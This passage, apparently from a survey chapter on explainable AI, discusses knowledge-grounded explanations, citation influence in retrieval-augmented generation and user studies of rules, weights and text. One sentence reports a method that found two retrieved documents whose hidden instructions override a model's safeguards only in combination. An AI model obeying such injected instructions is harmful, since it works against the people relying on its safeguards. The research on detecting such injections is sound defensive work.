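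Failed predictions are more informative than successful ones. If the model repeatedly violates an explanation's stated principle in a nearly identical case, the explanation is at best incomplete, whatever is happening inside the model. This suggests choosing follow-up questions that separate the stated reason from the most likely alternatives, instead of drawing them from ordinary records. The bank could take an applicant whom the model refused for "low income", change only the postcode, and run both versions many times. If the refusals turn into approvals, the applicant's letter left out a decisive factor, even if such letters predict the model's decisions well on average.

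## Explanations that draw on outside knowledge

The last of Dana's four explanations cited the 40% limit on debt-to-income ratios in the bank's responsible-lending guideline. Knowledge-grounded explanations like this one support a prediction with an outside source, such as a hierarchy of terms, a graph of facts, a guideline or a retrieved document. Dana can look up the limit, but she has no way to check a language model's account of its own reasoning. An outside source can also supply reasons that the model doesn't contain, but this also means the source may have played no part in the prediction.

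### The medical reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections by applying hand-written rules. When it asked a question, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule that needed the answer. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times and gets three rules:

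- Someone who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed.
- Someone who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids.
- If a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, and only circumstantial evidence is available, the cause may be E. coli or one of two other bacteria.

These explanations were faithful because MYCIN used exactly these rules. But a medical student could read all three and still not know why steroid use suggests an E. coli infection. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection, and none of the rules includes this fact. Another rule prevents MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth, but MYCIN could apply the rule without that knowledge, so nobody had put it in.

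Clancey found these gaps while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach students. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. For example, it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

He proposed adding three kinds of knowledge to the rules. For the steroids rule, they would be:

- Strategy: look for anything that widens the range of possible causes.
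- Structure: steroids are one of the things that make a patient a compromised host, and E. coli belongs to the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
- Support: the causal argument about the immune response.

Simple rules need less. A rule that male patients are not pregnant needs only a note that it states a fact about the world.

When Clancey's group asked doctors to justify rules they followed, the doctors often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. The reason added to a rule could therefore be a good argument for it without describing how any doctor or program had reached the conclusion. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later called such additions "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

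Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program explained itself by translating its code into English, so it could report that it had set a reduction factor for high calcium to 0.75, but not that high calcium and digitalis together can disturb the heart's rhythm. The programmer needed that fact to write the code, but the code ran without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. Attaching a prewritten reason to each step was risky, because someone could later change the code and forget to change the text.

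His solution, XPLAIN, uses an automatic programmer to write the advisor. The programmer starts from an abstract goal and refines it into code, using a store of medical facts and general treatment principles, and records each refinement. When a doctor asks why the advisor lowered a dose, XPLAIN uses the record to find the fact about calcium that led to that piece of code, so the medical reason it gives is one that helped determine the advice. Dana's bank has no such record, because the guideline played no part in building its 400 trees.

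### Restricting rules to familiar terms

With a learned model, outside knowledge can still determine which terms an explanation uses. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. One for loans might state that a loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, used ontologies to modify TREPAN, the algorithm that extracts a surrogate tree from a model. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, prefers features that correspond to general concepts, on the hypothesis that people understand these more easily. It measures how specific a feature X is by

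IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts that fall under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology),

where X counts as falling under itself. It then multiplies the usual score of a split on X (how well it separates the predictions) by 1 − IC(X). In a small ontology with 13 concepts, a feature with two concepts under it has an IC of 0.73, so it keeps only 27% of its score. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a score of zero.

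Confalonieri and colleagues show two small trees extracted from the same neural network for loan decisions, the second with the help of an ontology. The ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so the second tree could not use either. It also gave priority to gender, which the ontology treats as more general than being married or self-employed. An applicant who read this tree might conclude that the bank gives gender a lot of weight and ignores credit history, but both impressions could result from the choice of ontology.

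Averaged over three tree sizes, fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.75% to 92.64% for a loan model and from 89.25% to 88.17% for a heart disease model. An auditor who looked only at fidelity could not tell that the ontology had removed a feature.

The trees were easier to use, however. Confalonieri and colleagues recruited 63 students, friends and acquaintances, who worked with trees of both kinds.

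| Task | Correct with TREPAN | Correct with Trepan Reloaded | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 → 24 |
| Judge whether a statement is true | 78% | 90% | 28 → 21 |
| Find a change that would reverse the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 → 58 |

These are large gains, but the study scored the answers against the tree, not the network. One statement was that an applicant's level of education can affect the decision. If the tree leaves out education, the correct answer is "false" even when the network uses it, so someone could get every question right and still misunderstand the network.

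*Concept Tree* (2019) uses outside knowledge to group related variables. When one of TREPAN's tests combines several conditions, their variables must all come from the same group. For example, a test might combine late payments with credit score, but it could not combine either with the loan amount. Confalonieri and colleagues report that this preserved fidelity on US economic data, but nobody tested whether people understood the trees better.

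Another approach is to look for the terms inside the network. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a method that trains a small extra network for each concept to detect, from the main network's internal activity, whether the concept is present. This links the vocabulary to something the model computed, but a concept can be detectable without having influenced the prediction.

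Even a rule-based model may need its rules translated into more familiar terms. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, worked with 301 rules that predict the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Several rules can apply to one patient, and their conditions use technical attributes. The researchers mapped these attributes to clinical factors. For example, four codes for kinds of radiotherapy became "radiotherapy technique". They then ranked the factors with tf-idf, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of a document, treating each rule as a document and each factor as a word. Because tf-idf is high for factors specific to a few rules, they reversed the scores to favour factors that many rules share.

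The reversal doesn't always achieve this. Suppose seven rules with equal coverage apply to a patient, and a factor makes up the same share of the conditions in every rule that mentions it. The factor's score before the reversal is then proportional to s × log(7/s), where s is the number of rules that mention it. This gives 1.95 for a factor in one rule and 2.24 for a factor in four. After the reversal, the factor in one rule therefore ranks higher.

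In a study by Umbrico and colleagues, 30 people rated a chart and a list of the factors as more interpretable and more useful than the rules. But the list omits the direction of each effect. For one patient, "never smoker" has a weight of 77%, and a doctor can't tell from this whether not smoking raised or lowered the estimated risk. The study collected only ratings, so it doesn't show whether anyone understood the predictions better.

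### Paths and rules from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "this director made this film". A film service could use a path through the graph to explain a recommendation, such as "We recommend this film because its director also made one you watched." This is the actual reason if the service picks films by following such paths. But if its model learned from viewing records, it may have picked the film because other customers watched both, and a second program may have looked for a path afterwards. In that case, the path doesn't show why the model picked the film, even if every fact in it is true.

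Programs can also mine a graph for general rules, such as that the husband of a child's mother is probably the child's father. In Freebase, a large general knowledge graph, a program called AMIE found the rule that rocket engines using hydrogen peroxide as an oxidiser come from the manufacturer NPO Energomash. If the graph listed 50 such engines and named this manufacturer for 30 of them, the rule's confidence would be 60%. If the graph contained 200 facts in total about who made which engine, the rule would account for 30 of them, so its head coverage would be 15%. A rule used to fill in a missing manufacturer is the reason for that prediction, but if a neural network made the prediction, the rule is only evidence that it is plausible.

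Mined rules are hard to read, partly because Freebase labels relations with strings such as "/travel/accommodation/price_range". In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) used language models to turn the rules into sentences and compared several prompts. Three trained annotators rated the sentences for 100 rules on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Information and instructions in the prompt | Language model | Correctness | Clarity |
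|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| The rule and the types of its variables | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.67 | 4.70 |

A variable's type indicates to the language model what a placeholder stands for, such as a championship event. In an earlier test on other rules, adding two worked examples to the prompt made no clear difference. The language models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

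For graphs that don't record types, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had Gemini infer them from three random cases of each rule. Correctness stayed high at 4.53. But for one rule about sports, all three cases came from tennis, so Gemini identified a variable as a tennis player, although the rule covered professional athletes in general.

A sentence counts as "correct" here if it contains every part of the rule in the right logical order, even if the rule itself is false. AMIE kept rules with a confidence as low as 10%. For one rule, Gemini wrote "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", which omits the rule's confidence and reads like a fact without exceptions. In rare cases, Gemini added that a rule was probably flawed. This remark isn't part of the rule, but it would help a reader decide whether to believe a prediction.

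### Support and influence of cited passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to a language model's prompt. The model's answer often cites these documents. If the bank used such a system to decide on loans, its letter to Dana might cite the guideline. A reader could then ask whether the guideline supports what the letter says and whether it affected the decision.

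| | The guideline changed the decision | The guideline made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the letter | It sets a 40% limit, and the model would otherwise have approved Dana | It sets a 40% limit, but the model refuses her without it too |
| It doesn't support the letter | It sets a 45% limit, which the model misread as 40% | It sets a 45% limit, and the model refused her for her postcode |

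Dana can check for support by reading the guideline. To check for influence, someone has to run the model again without it.

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, point to studies from 2023 and 2024 in which even the best models of the time could produce highly inaccurate citations. A citation to a real document that says something slightly different from the claim is harder to catch than one to a document that doesn't exist, because the reader has to find the passage and compare it with the claim.

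### Which documents an answer depends on

To measure influence, Rorseth and colleagues look for rules that link the retrieved documents to the answer. Let s be the set of retrieved documents, M(t) the answer when the model receives only the subset t, and O a test that returns 1 if the answer has some property, such as being a refusal. A retention rule for a group of documents g holds if

for every subset t of s: if t contains all of g, then O(M(t)) = 1.

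An omission rule holds if

for every subset t of s: if t contains none of g, then O(M(t)) = 1.

A retention rule therefore lists documents that suffice for an answer. Like an abductive explanation, it holds without exception, but its conditions concern documents instead of features. When O tests for approval, an omission rule lists documents whose removal prevents a refusal.

Suppose the bank's system retrieves the guideline, a memo on late payments and a leaflet on loan terms. The table shows three ways the model's decision on Dana could depend on these documents.

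| Documents in the prompt | Only the guideline matters | Guideline or memo is enough | No document matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | approve | approve | refuse |
| Leaflet | approve | approve | refuse |
| Memo | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Memo, leaflet | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Guideline | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Guideline, leaflet | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Guideline, memo | refuse | refuse | refuse |
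| All three | refuse | refuse | refuse |

With all three documents in the prompt, the model refuses Dana in every column, and its letter could cite the guideline each time. If only the guideline matters, the model refuses Dana exactly when the prompt includes it. If either the guideline or the memo is enough for a refusal, the bank has to remove both to get an approval. If no document matters, the shortest retention rule has no conditions, because the model refuses Dana whichever documents the prompt includes.

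Even then, the model might have used the guideline when it was available and relied on something else when it wasn't. The rules show what the decision depends on, but not which sentences the model used on a particular run. They also treat each document as a unit, so they can't show whether the model misread it.

The search starts with all the documents and works down to smaller groups. If the model approves Dana when it has the memo and the leaflet, neither document alone can guarantee a refusal, so the program can skip both. Ten documents allow 1,024 combinations. In tests with GPT-5 mini, the search needed about 500 calls to the model to find all retention rules for ten documents and about 250 to find all omission rules. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially, Rorseth and colleagues suggest testing larger collections in groups and splitting only the groups that matter. They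 illustrate this with 50 documents that contain hidden instructions meant to override a model's safeguards. The method needs at most 78 calls to find two that work only in combination, which testing each document separately would have missed.

They also tested three commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 50 questions that each require facts from two sources. The models received these two sources and three irrelevant ones, with instructions to answer "N/A" if the sources were insufficient. They often answered correctly even when one or both of the necessary sources were missing, which would not have happened if they had relied on the sources. Taking the majority of up to ten answers hardly changed this.

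Some of these answers can be explained by useful information in the supposedly irrelevant sources. For example, one question asked whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, and the sources gave release dates for early Beastie Boys songs. In other cases, the sources lacked the information, and the models guessed despite their instructions, often correctly. Rorseth and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the answers in training, because the questions come from Wikipedia. If such a model had cited the right source, the citation would have supported an answer that the model could give without that source. But the experiment didn't require citations, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real ones.

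### When evidence matters more than the model's reason

A doctor who asks a language model whether pulmonary rehabilitation helps patients with Long COVID can settle the question by reading a passage from a good clinical trial. The passage is useful even if the model had learned the answer in training and the trial had no effect on its output. A perfectly faithful account of the model's computation would be less useful to the doctor, because the model could have computed a wrong answer.

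The same defence applies to Clancey's additions to MYCIN. The program never used the fact that tetracycline blackens children's teeth, but a doctor who knows it can weigh discoloured teeth against a dangerous infection and decide whether to make an exception.

This defence works only if the evidence is sound and the reader sees enough of it. In a case study by Rorseth and colleagues, a medical chatbot answers the question about rehabilitation using five retrieved documents. Whenever two particular documents are both present, it understates the treatment's benefits relative to the clinical evidence. Its citations might fully support the answer, so a doctor who checked them would become more confident in a mistake. The retention rule is more useful here because it shows the people who maintain the database which two documents to review.

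The defence is weakest for decisions such as Dana's. The guideline can't show whether she would have repaid, and she wants to know what the bank acted on. US lenders must also give reasons they actually considered. If she paid off debts until her ratio was 39%, she would meet the guideline, but the bank might still refuse her based on the output of the 400 trees. The bank could make its citation accurate by enforcing the 40% limit before it runs the model, but it would then also have to refuse the applicant with Dana's current ratio and a credit score of 780.

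## What people understand from rules, weights and text

An accurate explanation is of little use to someone who misreads it. Some studies comparing rules, weights and text test what people can do with an explanation, while others only measure how well people think they understood it. The two methods often give different results.

### Forecasts from anchors and from LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can use anchors, short rules that almost guarantee a prediction, with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students browsed ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. In each round they forecast the model's output for ten new cases. They used anchors for one dataset and LIME's feature weights for the other, then did a similar task with a system that answers questions about photographs. They could answer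 "I don't know" and were told to make a forecast only if they were very confident.

In the table, each cell gives the result for anchors and then for LIME. The last two columns follow from multiplying the first two.

| Data and number of explanations | Human precision | Cases forecast | Correct forecasts per 100 cases | Wrong forecasts per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 100% / 68.3% | 43.1% / 89.2% | 43 / 61 | 0 / 28 |
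| Income, two | 87.4% / 89.9% | 62.3% / 78.5% | 54 / 71 | 8 / 8 |
| Rearrest, one | 97.8% / 98.1% | 24.6% / 55.4% | 24 / 54 | 1 / 1 |
| Rearrest, two | 95.8% / 72.9% | 45.4% / 63.1% | 43 / 46 | 2 / 17 |
| First photograph, one | 93.0% / 57.5% | 31.9% / 71.5% | 30 / 41 | 2 / 30 |
| Second photograph, one | 98.9% / 76.3% | 27.3% / 54.2% | 27 / 41 | 0 / 13 |

Students did not always do better with anchors than with LIME. After one explanation of the rearrest model, those with LIME were just as precise and made more than twice as many forecasts. After two explanations of the income model, they were slightly ahead on both measures. Oddly, a second explanation sometimes lowered precision. It fell from 98% to 73% with LIME on the rearrest model, and from 100% to 87% with anchors on the income model. Only about 13 students contributed to each figure, so no single row is strong evidence.

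The pattern across rows is more reliable. Students with LIME made more correct forecasts in all six comparisons, but in four of them they also made far more wrong ones. Which explanation is better depends on how harmful a wrong forecast is. A bank clerk who can look up the model's decision when unsure would do better with anchors, while one who has to tell every customer something might do better with LIME. LIME did worst on the first photograph, where students were less precise with its weights than with no explanation (57.5% against 61.5%) yet answered 72% of the questions instead of 40%.

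Anchors also took less time in every comparison. For the income model, students needed 13 seconds per forecast with one anchor and 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. Two students expected to be more precise with LIME, but both were more precise with anchors.

Other experiments have favoured weights. *Rules or Weights?*, by Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), reviews this conflicting evidence. It reports that Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that LIME helped people predict a model's output more than rules did, but that neither form had a clear advantage when people had to predict the output for an altered case.

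### Trees and weights for wine and mushrooms

To find out why such results conflict, Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 340 people recruited online. They trained two neural networks, each using six features, one to judge the quality of wine from its chemistry and the other to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They labelled the predictions "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that nobody could answer from what they knew about mushrooms.

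The explanations were global surrogates, whereas anchors and LIME's weights are local. One group saw a small decision tree, another saw the weights of a linear model, and a third saw one or the other at random in each trial. The researchers chose cases so that every surrogate agreed with its network 90% of the time. Each participant made 40 forecasts and then tried 40 times to reverse a prediction by changing one feature. The researchers showed the explanation in some trials and hid it in others, which separates reading an explanation from remembering it. Participants had to choose an answer every time, even when unsure.

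These are the clearest differences between the two forms:

| Task | Accuracy with the tree | Accuracy with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Forecast for wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse a prediction for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

For wine, people made more accurate forecasts with weights than with the tree only after the tree was hidden. While they could see the tree, they were right 74.8% of the time. Hiding the tree also lowered accuracy for mushrooms, from 78.7% to 63.9%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference for either dataset, so people evidently had more trouble remembering the tree than reading it.

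The tree probably had an advantage for mushrooms because, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out, the mushroom data contain more nonlinear relationships. For example, if a bank's model rates very small and very large loans as risky and medium ones as safe, a tree can show this with two tests on the loan amount, but a single weight can only make risk rise or fall with the amount. The mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, so part of its advantage may come from its size.

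People found it harder to work out how to reverse a prediction than to forecast one, whichever explanation they had seen. This matters for applicants like Dana, who want to know what to change. The general public may do worse than these participants, because the researchers excluded another 300 volunteers who failed a simple comprehension check, almost half of everyone who started.

### How readers work with an explanation

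Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while using the same kinds of explanation. The students worked with each form in several ways.

With weights, some students multiplied each feature's value by its weight and roughly added the results, often ignoring the small ones. Others avoided arithmetic and formed an overall impression by remembering which features counted for and against a prediction and checking whether each value was high or low. With a tree, students followed the tests from top to bottom. Once the tree was hidden, they had to recall each feature, its threshold and the next branch in order, and several recalled the wrong threshold. This helps explain why trees were harder to remember, because forgetting a test near the top of a tree stops someone from reaching the rest, whereas they can still use the other weights after forgetting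 one.

To reverse a prediction, students given weights either calculated the change they needed or estimated it intuitively. Students given decision trees picked a test, usually at the top or bottom of the path, and moved the value across its threshold. Both groups sometimes repeated a change they had made earlier, although it might not work for the new case.

The researchers built these seven strategies into CoXAM, a computer model of a reader. The simulated reader picks the strategy s with the highest value

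V(s) = U(s) − γ × T(s),

where U(s) is the probability that the strategy gives the right answer, T(s) is the expected time in seconds, and γ is the cost of a second to this reader. Suppose that adding up weights is right 76% of the time and takes 11 seconds, while following a tree is right 74% of the time and takes 9. With γ at 0.02, the values are 0.54 and 0.56, so the reader follows the tree even though adding up weights is more accurate. With γ at 0.005, time matters less and the reader adds up the weights.

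The time and the chance of error also depend on the case. For a reader who uses weights, CoXAM measures how clear a case is by

e = |Σ wᵣxᵣ| / Σ |wᵣxᵣ|,

where wᵣ is the weight of feature r and xᵣ its value. If four features contribute +12, +9, +5 and −3, the total is 23 and the sum of the sizes is 29, so e is 0.79 and the answer is obvious. If they contribute +12, −9, +2 and −4, e is 1/27, or about 0.04, and a small slip in mental arithmetic reverses the answer. For a reader who follows a tree, a case is clearer the further its values lie from the thresholds.

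In the simulations, the reader's strategy mattered as much as the form of explanation. For wine, simulated readers who did the arithmetic were right only 48.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while those who went by overall impression were right 73.3% of the time. For mushrooms, arithmetic worked better (62.7% against 52.8%). The researchers attribute this difference to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental sums harder. If they are right, the same weights could seem a good or bad explanation depending on the units of the features. A bank might help its clerks, for example, by expressing income in thousands of dollars, without changing the model.

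CoXAM reproduced the average accuracy of forecasts in each condition with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points for reversals. But the researchers fitted CoXAM to the same participants' results, and they used it to infer each person's strategy rather than observing the strategy directly. Other combinations of strategies might fit equally well.

Still, the account suggests why readers did better with rules in some studies and with weights in others. Rules should work well when readers can see them, when the model's behaviour changes at thresholds and when readers may decline to answer. An anchor is a single short path, so it is easy to remember, and the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study could abstain wherever it didn't apply. Weights should work better when readers must rely on memory or answer every time, provided the model is close to linear. This explanation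 is plausible but untested, because CoXAM has not yet reproduced those studies' results.

### Length, new terms and layout

Increasing the small wine and mushroom trees from two levels of tests to three had no significant effect on accuracy, nor did showing six weights instead of three. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, varied the size of rule sets over a wider range.

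Participants judged meals for invented aliens, whose tastes nobody could know in advance. In each question, they read some facts about an alien (for example, that it was the weekend and the alien was coughing), a set of rules about its preferences and a recommended meal. They then decided whether the meal followed from the rules. A parallel version used symptoms and drugs. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 452 who passed enough practice questions.

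Each table cell gives the estimated effect in the meal version, then in the drug version. People rated each explanation from 1 to 10.

| Change to the rules | Seconds per question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | −0.17 / −0.19 |
| One more term in a rule's conclusion | +1.3 / +1.7 | −0.19 / −0.03 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | −0.21 / −0.02 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of defining them | −15.3 / −11.8 | +0.30 / +0.37 |
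| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | +2.4 / +2.1 | −0.18 / −0.15 |

Going from two lines to ten added about half a minute per question. Longer conclusions had a smaller effect on time, and that effect could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests.

Narayanan's participants were slower when rules defined a new term than when they repeated the full condition, and perhaps liked the definitions less, which surprised the researchers. For example, a bank's rules might define "stretched" as "a ratio above 40% or at least two late payments" and then refuse stretched applicants with low credit scores. These rules look tidier, but a reader has to find the definition, check it and apply the result in another line. By contrast, Confalonieri and colleagues' participants worked faster with trees that favoured general concepts from an ontology. One difference is that they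 already knew concepts such as gender, whereas Narayanan's participants had to learn that a coughing alien meant "windy".

Accuracy changed little, and in the drug version it rose with the number of new concepts. The researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who made many mistakes on the practice questions, so difficulty would mainly slow people down. An applicant reading a letter at home has no such instructions and may give up. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, without a machine-learning model. The study measured how much effort people need to check a rule set, which they must do before they can learn anything about a model from it.

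Layout can matter as well as length. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules for credit scoring in 2011. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the decision for each. For a bank that refuses people with both a high ratio and a low score, it might look like this:

| Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or below | Any | Approve |
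| Above 40% | 660 or above | Approve |
| Above 40% | Below 660 | Refuse |

According to Narayanan and colleagues, people preferred the tables and also answered more accurately with them. Huysmans and colleagues also found that larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim note in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019) that this effect was weaker in parts of the study. In a 1992 experiment with games, however, Subramanian and colleagues found that people preferred trees to tables.

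The structure of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Lakkaraju and colleagues objected to rule lists because each rule depends on those before it. In their user study, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists.

### When longer rules are more convincing

Designers of rule learners usually assume that shorter rules are better for people. Fürnkranz and colleagues dispute this. They distinguish comprehensibility, which is how accurately people can apply a model to new cases, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They grant that short rules are easier to apply but argue that long ones can be more convincing.

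In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short. They preferred an explanation that listed every attribute, with weights for and against the diagnosis. Similarly, the rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out elephants among animals, but a description that also mentions size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better idea of what an elephant is.

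Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the idea with 390 online workers and nearly 3,000 judgements. In the first experiment, each question showed a short rule and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases, and people indicated which was more plausible. One short rule predicted that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The longer rule required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The researchers measured how rule length correlated with preference using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 if length makes no difference and positive if people prefer longer rules. It was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for the quality of life in cities. It was not significantly different from zero for films (−0.01) or traffic accidents (0.05).

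Some of this preference may come from misreading the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. If a bank writes that it refuses "applicants with high debts and low credit scores", someone with high debts and an excellent score may wrongly expect a refusal. A reader who makes this mistake would think that each added condition makes a rule apply to more people, when it actually applies to fewer.

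To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with extra test questions that people could answer correctly only if they read "and" as requiring all the conditions. The failure rate on the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained clear for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). The quiz may also have selected more careful readers, so the change for cities may not be due to how people read "and".

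A third experiment with films added two numbers to each rule. Confidence was the share of matching films for which the rule was right, which is like rule precision except that it counts real outcomes instead of a model's predictions. Support was the amount of evidence behind the rule. One pair of rules predicted that a film would be rated as bad:

| Rule | Matching films | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
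| English-language film | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| English-language film released in 2010 | 55 | 29 | 53% |

The difference between 52% and 53% means nothing with only 55 films in the second group. But across the rule pairs, people preferred rules with higher confidence (τ = 0.24) and showed no significant preference based on support (τ = −0.08), even though both numbers were shown. When the numbers were hidden, neither was linked to preference. If a bank printed "95% of such applicants are refused" next to a rule, people would probably find the rule more convincing, whether the figure came from 20 applicants or 20,000.

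Narayanan and colleagues' participants, by contrast, liked rule sets less as they grew. They had to work through the rules to answer a question, so each added line meant more searching. The online workers only had to compare two single rules, and an extra condition could make one look better supported with almost no extra effort. Neither result shows that longer rules would help people predict a model's output. Dana might accept a four-condition reason more readily than a two-condition one, even if the extra conditions were redundant, like the loan condition in her path through the bank's small tree.

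### Text compared with tables, charts and highlighted words

Readers tend to like explanations that put numbers into sentences, but it is less clear whether they understand more. In *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) gave 16 people a table of LIME's weights for a refused loan from the German credit data, and gave 23 people the same information in paragraphs generated from a template. The table was not easy to read because it listed weights such as −0.4091315961509456 without rounding them.

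| Question | Table | Text | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well did you understand the decision? (1–5) | 3.63 | 4.35 | Yes |
| How easy was the explanation to read? (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.96 | No |
| Which feature mattered most? (correct) | 81% | 91% | No |
| Which features favoured giving credit? (correct) | 90% | 64% | Yes |
| Which features favoured refusal? (correct) | 93% | 83% | No |
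| Was it a close decision? (1–5, where 1 is correct) | 2.00 | 1.30 | Yes |

People with the text felt they understood the decision better, but they were much worse at identifying the features in the applicant's favour. This is probably because those features came at the end of the text, in a long sentence about minor influences, whereas readers of the table could pick them out by the absence of a minus sign. People with the text were better at judging whether the decision was close. This may be because the text stated that 81% of the total influence was towards refusal and 19% towards credit, which readers of the table would have had to work out.

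For Dana's letter, this suggests that the order and emphasis of sentences matter more than the choice between sentences and a table. Forrest and colleagues concluded that their text overloaded readers by mentioning every feature. They tested only one decision, and 31 of their 39 participants were men, so a better text or another group of readers might give different results.

In *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues compared a text explanation with a chart. They gave 120 spreadsheet users a real spreadsheet in which a machine-learning tool had correctly marked three faulty formulas. Participants described what was wrong with each formula, and two researchers scored the answers from 0 to 2 without knowing which explanation each person had seen.

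One group saw only the tool's suspicion score, such as 81%. A second saw a bar chart of the three features with the largest LIME weights. A third read a sentence about each of these features, such as "There is an unusual number of references to other cells." The fourth read an expert's specific explanation, such as "The reference to cell G31 is missing in this formula."

| Explanation | Understanding of the faults (0–2) | Usability rating (0–100) | Positive / negative comments |
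|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's text | 1.83 | 82.3 | 32 / 3 |
| Text from LIME | 1.58 | 79.5 | 31 / 6 |
| Suspicion score only | 1.40 | 67.3 | 13 / 10 |
| Chart from LIME | 1.12 | 68.0 | 18 / 18 |

The chart did worse than no explanation, although this difference was not significant. Some participants had misread the bars. The automatic text was significantly better than the chart only for the most complicated of the three formulas, and it was not significantly better than the bare score for any of them. So the experiment gives good evidence that spreadsheet users prefer the text, but much weaker evidence that it helped them find out what was wrong.

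Trust followed a different pattern from understanding. People shown the chart trusted the tool about as much as people shown the automatic text, and those shown only the score trusted it least. Mukhtar and colleagues speculate that numbers and bars look formal enough to inspire trust even when people can't interpret them.

The comparison also changed the wording along with the format. The chart labelled one bar "Missing neighbor cells (top/left)", while the text explained that references to cells above or to the left might be missing. A chart with the same sentences next to its bars might have worked as well as the text. The score measured whether people understood the spreadsheet's faults, which they could sometimes find without understanding the tool, and the expert's text did best partly because it contained the answer.

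The gap between ratings and understanding is hardest to judge when a study collects only ratings. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a review is genuine. People mentioned cues such as personal detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers put these cues into prompts for a language model, which wrote explanations of the classifier's predictions.

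In the main experiment, 166 people compared these texts with the more usual display, which highlights the words that most influenced the classifier. They rated the texts more favourably on measures including understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. Highlighted words are often unhelpful for this task because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. But the language model wrote its explanations around reasons that people already found convincing, so one would expect high ratings even if the classifier had relied on something else. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that free text can over-persuade readers without improving their understanding. They could have tested understanding by asking participants to predict the classifier's verdict on new reviews.

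### What readers assume, and what they already know

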